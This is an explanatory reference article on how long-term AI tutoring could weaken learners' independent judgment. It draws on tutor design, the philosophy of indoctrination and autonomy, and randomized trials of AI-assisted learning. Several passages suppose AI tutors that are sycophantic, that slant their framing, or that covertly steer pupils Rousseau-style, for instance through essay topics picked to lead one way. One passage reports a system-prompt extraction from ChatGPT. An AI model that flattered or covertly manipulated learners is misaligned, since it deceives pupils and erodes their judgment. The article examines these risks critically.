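# Preserving a learner's independent judgment under years of one-on-one AI tutoring

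## What a long-term AI tutor is and how it can weaken judgment

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach one learner in conversation, usually with written instructions, a curriculum and a memory of past sessions. Schools and families use them for mathematics, reading, writing and most other subjects. A child who starts with one at eight could still be using it, or its successor, at eighteen.

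That prospect raises a worry about independent judgment, which is the ability and readiness to reach, defend and revise one's own conclusions without the tutor. Adults with independent judgment still rely heavily on others, such as doctors and encyclopedias, but they can also tell when an answer looks wrong and make progress on a question when nobody is around to ask.

### The parts of an AI tutor

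The central component is a large language model. Its makers fit billions of numerical settings to a vast body of text so that the model can continue a passage plausibly, then train it further to follow instructions and converse. Such a model tends to answer whatever people ask, so if a pupil enters an equation, it will solve it. Developers turn the model into a tutor largely by adding a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the software inserts before the pupil's first message and that the pupil does not normally see. For example, developers may instruct the model to ask what the pupil has already tried and to hold back the final answer.

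ChatGPT's teaching setting, study mode, began as a set of custom system instructions, according to OpenAI's July 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing study mode*. The company could revise these instructions quickly, but they made the chatbot's behavior somewhat inconsistent, and it planned to train the behavior into its main models later. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used several methods to get ChatGPT to print the instructions and received the same text each time, which suggests that the text was genuine.

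*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller description of the design of Khanmigo, the tutor made by the American nonprofit Khan Academy. When a pupil stuck on a mathematics exercise sends a message, a moderation step screens it. A component named the Math Agent then checks the pupil's working with ordinary mathematical software, because language models make arithmetic mistakes, and flags any errors. The system adds those findings to a prompt that already contains the exercise and its correct answer, and the main model then writes a reply.

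The curriculum also reaches the model through the prompt. Google (2026) explained in August that when a pupil picks an assignment in Google Classroom, software that teachers use to set and collect work, the prompt to its Gemini model includes the assignment's title, its instructions and the teacher's materials. A whole course is too long to include this way, so developers often use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds the passages relevant to the pupil's question and adds only those to the prompt. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes such a tutor for a programming course, which is meant to base its replies only on approved material. Retrieval steers the model toward the course material, but the model still retains what it learned in training.

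The model behind an AI tutor keeps nothing about a pupil from one conversation to the next, so the surrounding software stores a record and inserts it into later prompts. Khanmigo's record includes recent right and wrong answers and prerequisite skills the pupil has yet to master. Khan Academy has also tried adding the pupil's chats on the same skill from the previous 24 hours. ChatGPT's memory can cover more. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* mentions learning goals, preferred styles of explanation and topics from past chats. In one experiment, Udeshi and colleagues gave Khanmigo the pupil's level on a five-step mastery scale, a definition of the scale, and a single further instruction: "Please tailor your tutoring style." They left the model to decide how to do so.

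Older tutoring software was much less open-ended. Most of it amounted to adaptive problem sets with hints and feedback, according to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026). The classic design combines an expert model that holds the solutions, a learner model that estimates the pupil's skills, and a tutor model that uses rules to pick the next problem or hint. Many learner models rely on *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which treats a skill as either present or absent and, after every answer, updates the probability that the pupil has it.

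Suppose the software puts the chance that a pupil can add fractions at 50%. It assumes that pupils who have the skill answer incorrectly 10% of the time and that pupils who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. A right answer raises the estimate to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. A wrong answer lowers it to about 11%. The full method then adds a small allowance for what the pupil learned from the attempt. An inspector can read every number in this calculation and every rule that depends on it.

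The inspector could also read every hint, because people had written them all in advance. An AI tutor composes its replies on the spot, and usually nobody reads them before the pupil does. Some developers try to combine the two approaches. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) presents a system in which fixed rules determine the teaching move, require an attempt before any hint and limit the number of hints, while the language model supplies only the wording. According to Vanacore and colleagues, many current tutors rely instead on the model's default behavior and a good prompt.

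For a learner's judgment, the wider range of subjects that tutoring software can now discuss matters at least as much as the change in method. Unlike a fractions program, a language model can discuss an election or any other topic, and its replies can carry *latent framing*, an unrequested slant in emphasis or wording that may be present even when every stated fact is correct.

### How many learners use one

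There are many surveys of AI use, but most ask about AI in general and do not separate a tutor from a chatbot that writes the essay. The research organization RAND found that the share of American middle schoolers using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025, and the share of high schoolers from 49% to 63%, as the trade publication K-12 Dive reported. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a RAND report from November, describes use among parents and teenagers as still rising fast, with richer parents using AI more and encouraging their children to do so.

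*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, but only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. It also found that 12% turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, so for some teenagers the relationship already extends beyond schoolwork.

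Khanmigo, a purpose-built tutor, averaged 269,000 interactions per weekday in the 2025–26 school year, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, but only around 15% of students with access engaged with it. Google opened Gemini in Classroom to students of all ages on August 10, 2026, where administrators allow it. Study mode is available on ChatGPT plans worldwide. Parents can schedule it for linked teenage accounts, and some institutions can require it.

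More students have access to AI tutors than use them. Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford center on tutoring, said in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the biggest finding about AI tutors so far is very low take-up. There is also organized resistance from parents in New York, who were demanding a moratorium on classroom AI when Keierleber reported on them in December 2026 in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. It is still unusual for a pupil to work with one AI tutor every day for years, and Khanmigo launched only in 2023.

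### Dependence and belief shift

*Dependence* is reliance on the tutor that lowers the learner's unaided performance (what they can do without the tutor) or their willingness to try without it. It often begins with *cognitive offloading*, which is handing a mental task to a tool. Offloading can be harmless or even useful, as when a pupil uses a calculator for long division and has more attention left for the physics. It becomes a problem when the pupil hands over the step they are supposed to be practicing.

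*Belief shift* is the difference between what a learner believes after contact with a tutor and what the learner would have believed without it. All teaching aims to cause some belief shift. For example, a pupil who arrives thinking that heavy objects always fall faster should leave without that belief. A shift is excessive when it goes beyond what a teacher may properly cause. Where that limit lies is an ethical question that cannot be settled by measurement.

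Either harm can occur without the other. An engineering student may be unable to solve integrals without the tutor, yet have the same political views she would have had if she had never used it. Another may write fluent essays unaided but base all of them on premises that came from the tutor.

Dependence on the tutor and unexamined acceptance of its views can also reinforce each other. Take a fourteen-year-old writing an essay on whether the United States was justified in dropping atomic bombs on Japan. For a year he has begun every essay by asking the tutor for an outline. This one opens with the lives that an invasion might have cost and reaches the civilian dead in its fourth point. Everything in it is true, but because he relies on the tutor for outlines, he has no list of his own to compare it with, and he adopts its order of importance. In class somebody objects that Japan was already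 close to surrender. He holds his view firmly but has never worked out the grounds for it, so that evening he asks the tutor for a reply. The reply is good, and he concludes that the tutor is better at this than he is, so he will ask sooner next time.

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, describe a similar loop. In their account, dependency often leads to overtrust, the uncritical acceptance of what the software produces, and ready-made answers nudge learners over time toward conventional reasoning. Students who lack confidence also lean on AI and avoid hard problems, which makes them less confident still. The paper synthesizes other people's research and makes each link plausible, but it does not follow any one learner through the whole loop.

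### What years of contact add

A single session could cause a small version of either harm, but the tutor's record of the learner grows over years. A good record lets the software skip what she has mastered and return to what she keeps getting wrong. It could also show which kinds of argument persuade her. Today's tutors, particularly Khanmigo, store much less than this, but the technique is not limited to recording progress in subjects like fractions.

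Pupils also grow familiar with a long-term tutor, and the qualities that help it teach well can also give it undue influence. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief, reports that many practitioners regard strong relationships as a key driver of effective human tutoring, which is a reason to keep a pupil with the same tutor. Vanacore and colleagues want AI tutors to reproduce the qualities of human conversation that motivate students and build a connection with them. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) warns that a human-like voice and persistent memory magnify the risk of over-reliance, and that learners may come to treat the software as a mentor or an authority. A tutor prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, would be pleasant to work with but would guide the pupil poorly. Familiarity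 might also make pupils less trusting. Qadir and Mumtaz discuss people's habit of abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, and a pupil who has caught many mistakes may be harder to lead than a newcomer.

A child learning with an AI tutor is still developing skills and beliefs that most adults already have. An accountant who leaves arithmetic to a spreadsheet may lose her skill through disuse, a pattern that Qadir and Mumtaz trace back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on automation, but she learned arithmetic first and could probably recover it. A nine-year-old who never plans a paragraph alone may not develop the skill at all. Similarly, adults usually bring opinions to a conversation about capital punishment, whereas a child may first encounter the question in that conversation.

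An AI tutor can also give many learners the same slant. Suppose that teachers' slants on a question vary independently around neutral, with a typical size of *s*. Averaged over the equally sized classes of *n* teachers, the slant is typically about *s*/√*n*, which is a hundredth of *s* for 10,000 teachers. If one tutor with a slant of *s* replaces them all, the average is *s*, however many pupils there are. The real contrast is weaker, because teachers share textbooks and a culture, and an AI tutor does not reply identically to everyone. Still, a single company can change how a whole population is taught in an afternoon. Udeshi and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months, some of which replaced one underlying model with another. A pupil who keeps one tutor for six years will probably be taught by several models under the same name.

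### How a trial isolates the tutor's effect

Both harms are defined by comparison with how the learner would have developed without the tutor. Nobody can observe the same fourteen-year-old both with and without the tutor, so researchers compare groups. In a *randomized trial*, they randomly assign learners either to the tutor or to a *control group* that carries on as usual or gets some other help. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, in motivation and family income as well as in ability. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the tutor caused the difference. Without random assignment, a difference between users and non-users may mostly reflect which kinds of children use a tutor. The result also depends on what the control group receives, since a tutor might work better than ordinary classwork but worse than an hour with a person.

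Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes a trial in Sierra Leone that assigned 48 mathematics classrooms, with nearly 1,800 pupils, either to eight weeks with a Gemini tutor or to regular classwork. Assigning whole classrooms makes pupils in the control group less likely to be exposed to the tutor. It also makes the estimate of the tutor's effect less precise, because classmates share a teacher and resemble one another.

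Companies constantly run randomized trials, which they call A/B tests. Most of Khan Academy's tests assign a version to each conversation, so one pupil may get version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. This is an efficient way to check whether pupils solve the next problem alone, but it is nearly useless for detecting effects that build up in a pupil over months, since the same pupil has had both versions.

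Researchers usually report the result as an *effect size* in standard deviations (SD), so they can compare results from tests with different scales. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the control group averages 60 points with an SD of 15, and the tutored group averages 63, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. In a school where scores varied less and the SD was 10, the same three points would be 0.3 SD, so equal effect sizes can reflect different amounts of learning.

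Finally, some pupils never open the software. An *intention-to-treat* estimate compares everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to the control group, regardless of use. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the tutored pupils reached the intended 12 hours, and Google reports one estimate for all the tutored pupils and another for that 69%. The second may partly reflect the diligence of pupils who put in the hours, whereas random assignment protects the first from this bias. But averaging over everyone assigned also dilutes any effect on the pupils who use the tutor. If 15% of pupils use a tutor and gain 0.4 SD from it, while the rest are unaffected, the intention-to-treat estimate is 0.06 SD. A loss of 0.4 SD among the same pupils would likewise appear as a loss of only 0.06 SD.

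## Deciding which influence on a learner is acceptable

All teaching changes beliefs, so a tutor cannot be required to have no influence. Whoever builds or buys a tutor needs another way to tell acceptable influence from excessive influence.

Excessive influence on a learner is usually called *indoctrination*, and every side in politics accuses the others of it. *Liberal Education's Antidote to Indoctrination*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, mentions secularists who see indoctrination in courses on biblical literacy and opponents of homeschooling who accuse parents of it. It asks whether the word is anything more than an insult for lessons one dislikes. According to *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), most philosophers who enter these disputes think it is, and they look for criteria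 to separate well-founded accusations from partisan ones.

### Four tests of indoctrination

*Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) sorts theories of indoctrination by whether they focus on the content, method or outcome of teaching. A fourth family focuses on the teacher's intention.

The content test, which defines indoctrination as teaching doctrines such as a religious creed or a political ideology, seems to misclassify some teachers. A biology teacher who gets a class to accept evolution by ridiculing anyone who asks about the evidence seems to be indoctrinating them, even though the theory is as well established as any in science. A teacher who argues openly for socialism and gives the best marks to the pupils who argue back doesn't seem to be indoctrinating them, although the test would classify this as indoctrination.

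The method test is instead whether beliefs are instilled "with no regard for argument or evidence," a phrase the Blog of the APA quotes. This is roughly how parents teach three-year-olds not to hit, and few people object. The test also misses cases like the outline for the essay on the atomic bombs, which contained only facts and arguments but was slanted by their order. Over several years, a tutor could lead a pupil to one side of a question using only sound arguments, by choosing which ones she met.

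Beddor (2023) gives counterexamples to the other two tests. In the first, Fred's teacher tells him that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and Fred comes to believe it dogmatically. His dogmatism is a bad outcome, but it seems wrong to say that the teacher indoctrinated him. In the second, Mark, a fervent Marxist who teaches political philosophy, can indoctrinate his students unwittingly, which suggests that a teacher can indoctrinate without deliberately causing uncritical belief. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, also denies that intention is necessary, and complains that the whole debate neglects the learner's experience.

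The intention test is the least useful of the four for AI tutors, because a model may slant its replies about capital punishment even if its developer never meant to influence pupils' views on it. The outcome test works better here than in Fred's case, where the question is whom to blame. If a randomized trial shows that a company's tutor makes pupils more dogmatic, the company has reason to change it, whoever is to blame. But the company must still decide which outcomes are bad, and that depends on what education is for and who has the authority to decide.

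### Education for autonomy

One answer is that education should equip children to choose their own lives. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known version of this answer in a 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future. Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights *in trust*, meaning that they cannot exercise these rights yet but other people can violate them in advance. For example, a six-year-old cannot choose a profession yet, but adults who never let her learn to read have already taken most of that choice away.

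In a master's thesis, Murdoch identifies the two grounds of Feinberg's case as the right of self-determination and the good of self-fulfillment. Both seem to require a self that does not exist yet, since the upbringing helps to form the adult who will later judge it. Feinberg replied that a child has a temperament and inclinations from very early on. Adults can work with these, and the child can take a growing part in decisions, so self-determination never has to begin from nothing.

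Two later philosophers made the demand more precise. Eamonn Callan, in *Creating Citizens* (1997), argued that parents may raise a child in their faith but may not make the child *servile*, meaning so ignorantly hostile to other ways of life that she can never seriously consider one. Harry Brighouse, in *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), argued on practical grounds that every child in a strict religious community needs the skills to compare ways of life. The community may suit most of its children and make one of them miserable, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Brighouse wanted schools to teach those skills without pressing pupils to use them on their parents' beliefs.

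Under this position, a tutor must do more than avoid pushing the learner. A tutor that remembers a girl likes horses and builds every reading passage around them may teach her to read very well while exposing her to fewer and fewer of the other subjects she might have come to love.

The idea of an open future can't be taken literally, though, because every education closes some options. A child who spends years practicing the violin may have no time to train seriously as a swimmer. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future, and holds that any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. It also matters whether a choice can be reversed. *The child's right to an open future* (2013), an article in medical ethics, examines whether Feinberg's principle applies to circumcision,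 which is permanent. A belief acquired at twelve is usually easier to undo, unless the pupil has also lost the ability to question it.

### The claims of parents and communities

*Two Concepts of Liberalism* (William Galston, 1995) argues that a liberal state exists to let people with different ideals live together, and that critical self-examination is only one of those ideals. Many decent people live by obedience to God or loyalty to a people. A state that uses its schools to make children skeptical of such lives takes sides in a disagreement it was meant to accommodate. Galston still wanted every child to learn the civic basics and to be able to leave their community as an adult.

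Shelley Burtt defended religious parents partly by arguing that a religious upbringing can support autonomy. A child raised in one coherent tradition can learn to reason from its texts and internal disagreements. The child also gains convictions that help her resist classmates and advertisers, who shape children at least as much as parents do. On this view, spending ten minutes on each of many worldviews may be a poor way to teach judgment.

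The leading American case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade and train them within the community. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish to become one. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the ruling as a test case for Feinberg's right because it shows what happens to a fifteen-year-old who has no say in her own education.

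The American Mind's *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education* applies the parental claim to AI tutors. The magazine belongs to the conservative Claremont Institute, and the article is openly partisan, motivated mainly by fear that the political left will control the values in educational AI. Two of its arguments hold regardless of a tutor's political slant. Parents can inspect a textbook, but the average family cannot establish what a language model might tell a child. A government could also impose an official view more easily on a handful of models than on all of a country's teachers, who can quietly ignore it.

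The article proposes testing every widely used model each year with a standard set of questions and publishing the results, letting families choose schools whose AI tools share their values, and letting parents obtain their children's chats and delete the stored data. An annual questionnaire would catch a tutor that slants its answer to a direct question, but it would probably miss one that mentions the same consideration first in every history lesson for three years. Giving parents access to chats raises the problem that troubled Douglas. A boy who has begun to doubt his family's religion may want to ask a tutor about it before he tells his parents, and he will not ask if they can read the transcript.

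Even at its strongest, the parental claim gives the company no authority. Yoder protected families from the state, and Galston's reasons concern the lives that families and communities build together. A software firm is neither a parent nor a congregation, so it cannot use these arguments to defend a tutor that moves children toward values that their parents reject and that no public body has decided to teach.

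### Relying on experts

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would end up with worse beliefs, though the autonomy position can suggest that a well-educated person does so. He held that a layperson's belief in a claim is rational if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could never follow the expert's evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

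Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article, and none could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." A patient may object to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can judge whether the objection is any good. So a rational patient may have to drop an objection that still seems right to her.

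Hardwig allowed a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

How far Hardwig's argument supports trust in an AI tutor depends on the subject. In his account, one person trusts another because the other has done the necessary inquiry, and any chain of trust must end with someone who holds the evidence. In algebra, an AI tutor can show the whole inquiry on the screen, but in history it mostly relays what other people found, and the pupil cannot see where the chain ends unless the tutor names them. The exception for interested parties also applies to a company that earns more when pupils come back. *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* (Tanchuk and Taylor, 2025) proposes judging whether such a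 tool deserves trust by its accuracy, epistemic motivation, inclusivity, accountability and reciprocal transparency, so a very accurate tutor could still do badly on the other four criteria.

Other philosophers accept part of Hardwig's argument. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still the right ideal for experts. A school does not know which of its pupils will become experts. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson's reasons are not evidence. If Almassi is right, a pupil who changes her mind because a reliable tutor contradicted her has responded to indirect evidence.

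Hardwig wrote about beliefs, which a pupil can adopt on an expert's word. Schools also teach abilities, such as fluency in French, which she can't acquire that way.

### John Stuart Mill and Emile

No child has yet spent ten years with an AI tutor, but the philosopher John Stuart Mill had a human tutor for about eleven. The historian James Mill taught him at home from age three, when he began Greek, until about fourteen. John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes the teaching in unusual detail.

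James Mill gave his son John Stuart some kinds of help at once and withheld others. They had no Greek–English dictionary, so the boy studied at the table where his father was writing and interrupted him to ask about every word he did not know. But "anything which could be found out by thinking I never was told," the younger Mill writes, until he had exhausted his own efforts. He remembers mostly failing. When he was about thirteen, his father lectured him on political economy during their daily walks. The next day the boy handed in a written account, which he had to rewrite until it was clear and tolerably complete. He then read Adam Smith and had to find the fallacies. He thought this method had made him a thinker in the subjects his father taught this way. He sometimes disagreed with his father, though for a long time only on minor points, and later he occasionally changed his father's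 mind.

James Mill taught values differently. He told his son John from the first that nobody could know how the world began, and added that it would be imprudent to say so in public. But he made sure John knew what other people had believed, and assigned him a good deal of church history. He also warned John about the Tory prejudices of a historian of Greece whom the boy loved to read, and the warning was so effective that John's sympathies were always opposed to the author's. John could have argued part of the case himself, but by his own account he was too much in awe of his father to be anything but subdued in his presence.

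The crisis came in the autumn of 1826, when Mill was twenty and devoted to reforming society as his father and Jeremy Bentham had proposed. He asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realized that he would not. Months of dejection followed. Mill thought his teachers had used praise and blame to attach his feelings to the right things, but had also trained him to analyze every such attachment until it came undone. He still had the skills for the work but no longer wanted to do it. He did not confide in his father, who he thought would not understand.

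Mill's recovery began with a passage in a French writer's memoirs that moved him to tears, and Wordsworth's poems helped to complete it. His new friend John Sterling admitted he had thought of him as a "made" man who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him. Over the next few years Mill rebuilt those opinions piece by piece. When the historian Macaulay attacked his father James Mill's theory of government, Mill decided that both men had the method wrong.

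The four tests disagree about this education. Its method was mostly argument, at least in logic and economics. James Mill's intentions were mixed, since he wanted his son to be able to think but also to have the right attachments. Judged by its outcome, the education looks like indoctrination in 1825 and much less like it in 1830. A child can evidently learn to reason very well and still adopt a teacher's goals without examining them, so tests of reasoning in economics would not have revealed the problem. But the evidence is John Stuart Mill's memory of his own childhood. He suspected that many people go through something similar, and nobody can say how he would have turned out at an ordinary school.

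Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762) describes an imaginary pupil whose tutor hardly ever gives an order. When Emile asks why he should learn where the forest lies in relation to the town, the tutor drops the subject. The next morning he leads Emile into the forest and pretends to be lost. Hungry and in tears, Emile works out the way home from the direction of the shadows at noon. He believes they got lost by accident. Rousseau says that subjection is most complete when it looks like freedom, and he advises the tutor to let the boy think he is in charge while the tutor actually is.

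Rousseau had a serious reason for hiding the tutor's plan from Emile. A child who follows instructions all day has no need of judgment, whereas Emile reasons constantly about things that matter to him and defers to nobody. He would do very well on unaided work. However, he cannot question the plan, because he does not know it exists. James Mill was harsher, but his son knew who was teaching him, and usually why, because Mill regularly explained his reasons.

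An AI tutor could easily follow Rousseau's plan, for example by offering a choice of three essay topics that it picked to lead the same way. A developer might reply that some topic has to come first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument for *nudges*, arrangements that steer people's choices while leaving every option open. He argues that people always choose within some arrangement, so objecting to arrangements as such is pointless. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, answers that many choices come out roughly the same under a large class of equivalent framings, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one that specialists built to produce an effect. A tutor has to put some topic first, but it can do so without consulting a record of which openings have persuaded this pupil before. Sunstein also holds that officials who use nudges owe citizens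 transparency, whereas Emile's tutor routinely hides his influence from Emile.

### A working standard

The following standard is this reference's own synthesis; none of the philosophers above proposes it as a whole. A tutor's influence on a learner is acceptable if:

1. the learner can do the work without the tutor;
2. the learner can give reasons for her views and state the best objection to them;
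3. the learner changes her view with the evidence, and not merely with the tutor's wording;
4. the learner would accept the influence if someone showed her how it worked.

"The work" in the first part means whatever the course set out to teach. With calculators, it was fairly easy to separate the pupil's work from the tool's. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *The calculator analogy*, point out that a calculator can add and divide a restaurant bill, but the pupil still has to know which numbers to enter and why to divide. A language model can also frame the problem and interpret the result, so a course that permits AI has to state in writing which steps the pupil must still do.

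The boy with the essay on the atomic bombs fails the first part because he cannot outline an essay alone. He fails the second because he has no answer when a classmate says that Japan was close to surrender. For the third, a teacher could find out whether he would have judged differently if he had learned the same facts in another order. For the fourth, he might be annoyed to learn that the order was based only on the model's habits. A six-year-old would fail most of these parts with any teacher, so the second and fourth must become more demanding with age. They also apply differently to settled questions, where stating the best objection includes knowing why it fails.

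Hardwig would reject the first part as a general ideal because nobody can do without experts, though he could accept it for the few fields in which a person chooses to be independent. He would reject the second wherever the reasons lie beyond the learner's training. The standard can partly accommodate his objections if a good explanation of why a source deserves trust counts as a reason. A pupil would then meet it if she accepted the age of the universe because astronomers using different methods agree on it. "The tutor said so" would be enough only if she could also explain why the tutor is reliable on astronomy.

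Galston would object to a state imposing the second and third parts as conditions on inherited faith. Some religious parents would reject the third outright, because they do not want their child's belief in God to depend on the evidence. Burtt could accept the second part if reasons from within a tradition count. For questions of faith, the standard therefore works best as a limit on the tutor, which should not move the child toward or away from belief, and not as a test for families. Feinberg, Callan and Brighouse could accept all four parts but would find them incomplete, because a child could meet all four without ever having heard of a way of life that would have suited her better.

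Rousseau would reject the fourth part, because his method depends on concealment. The end of his book also shows a weakness in the fourth part. The grown Emile, about to become a father, asks the tutor to go on advising and governing him. A pupil shaped thoroughly enough by a tutor may approve of everything the tutor did, so his approval alone is poor evidence. A developer applying the fourth part should also describe the method to parents and to learners of the same age who have never used the tutor.

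## Checking whether tutoring builds unaided ability

The first part of the working standard is that the learner can do the work without the tutor. Researchers can check this by giving an exam without the tutor. Several teams have done this with AI tutors. In some trials, learners who had practiced with AI did worse than learners who never had it, and in others they did better.

### The human benchmark

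In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor finished about two standard deviations above pupils who learned the same material in an ordinary class. A gain that large would move an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. Bloom asked how schools could get the same result at a price they could afford. He called this the two-sigma problem, after the symbol for standard deviation, and developers of AI tutors still cite it.

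Later research has found much smaller effects. Bloom relied on short experiments by two of his doctoral students. The tutored pupils also took regular tests and corrected their mistakes before moving on, so having a tutor was not the only difference. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring across randomized trials at roughly 0.3 SD, which would take the same pupil to about the 62nd percentile. Few school programs have a larger effect, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year. Mathematics practice software without a language model generally adds between 0.05 and 0.20 SD. An AI tutor would therefore need to add about 0.3 SD to match a typical human tutor, while a gain of 0.1 SD would match software that schools have had for years.

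### Practice with answers on demand

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a high school in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani, a professor at the Wharton School, and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils to practice mathematics with their books and notes, with ordinary GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold answers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed the topic, the pupils practiced, and then everyone took an exam without books or AI.

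During practice, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group, and pupils with the guarded version scored 127% higher, according to an account on the website Live in the Future. On the exam, the ordinary GPT-4 group scored 17% below the control group, while the guarded group about matched it. The guardrails prevented the loss, but despite their higher practice scores, pupils in the guarded group learned no more than pupils with a textbook. This limits what the trial shows about guardrails, though people often cite it as proof that they work.

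The two versions also differed in accuracy. The guarded version's prompt included the correct solution to each problem, but ordinary GPT-4 had to solve the problem itself and got it wrong about half the time. Some pupils may have done badly on the exam because they had studied wrong answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026), reports three online experiments of 10 to 15 minutes each, with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some alone and some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, against 11% for the control group.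 The researchers treat a skip as giving up, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Errors by GPT-5 cannot explain these results, because the researchers gave it the solutions in advance.

This first experiment had a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. It removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. For the second experiment, with 667 people, they screened everyone on three easy problems before any AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% in the AI group, 77% in the control group). The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions.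 Afterwards, the AI group solved 76% unaided and the control group 89%, and the AI group again skipped more, 8% against 1%. The AI group therefore scored lower in all three experiments, but the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This does not show that hints are harmless, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI. Ignoring an AI cannot teach people more than not having one, so this group was probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the short pretest did not detect a difference. Similar differences could explain the good results of the people who asked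 for hints.

Adults don't forget fractions in 13 minutes, so the participants who had AI probably missed some useful practice or found it hard to make an effort again. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

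In a much longer experiment, Bastani, Stefanos Poulidis and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 students in chess clubs for three months with a purpose-built AI tutor, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. All the students received automatic tips at moments the software chose, and a random half could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. The students with only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. The difference remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks after the training.

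The students who could ask for help did so sparingly at first, but by the end of the three months they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews they said they knew this was bad for their chess, and one pointed out that the button would not help him win against people. Strong players overused it too, and students who played for enjoyment held back only somewhat more. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the automatic tips were better than ordinary practice.

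### An hour or less of studying with a tutor

Unrestricted access to an AI tutor can also help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students in Berlin study an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then take a multiple-choice test without the book or AI. A control group had only the text, a second group could question a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor.

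Students with free access to the AI scored 0.34 SD above the control group. Those who had to read before the chat opened scored only 0.13 SD above the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the students who read first to do best. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests, because a gap at least that large would appear about seven times in a hundred if the two arrangements worked equally well. The students who had to read first sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chat opened, while those with free access mixed questions with reading. Gains were largest among students who knew less at the start and those who reported that they rarely procrastinated.

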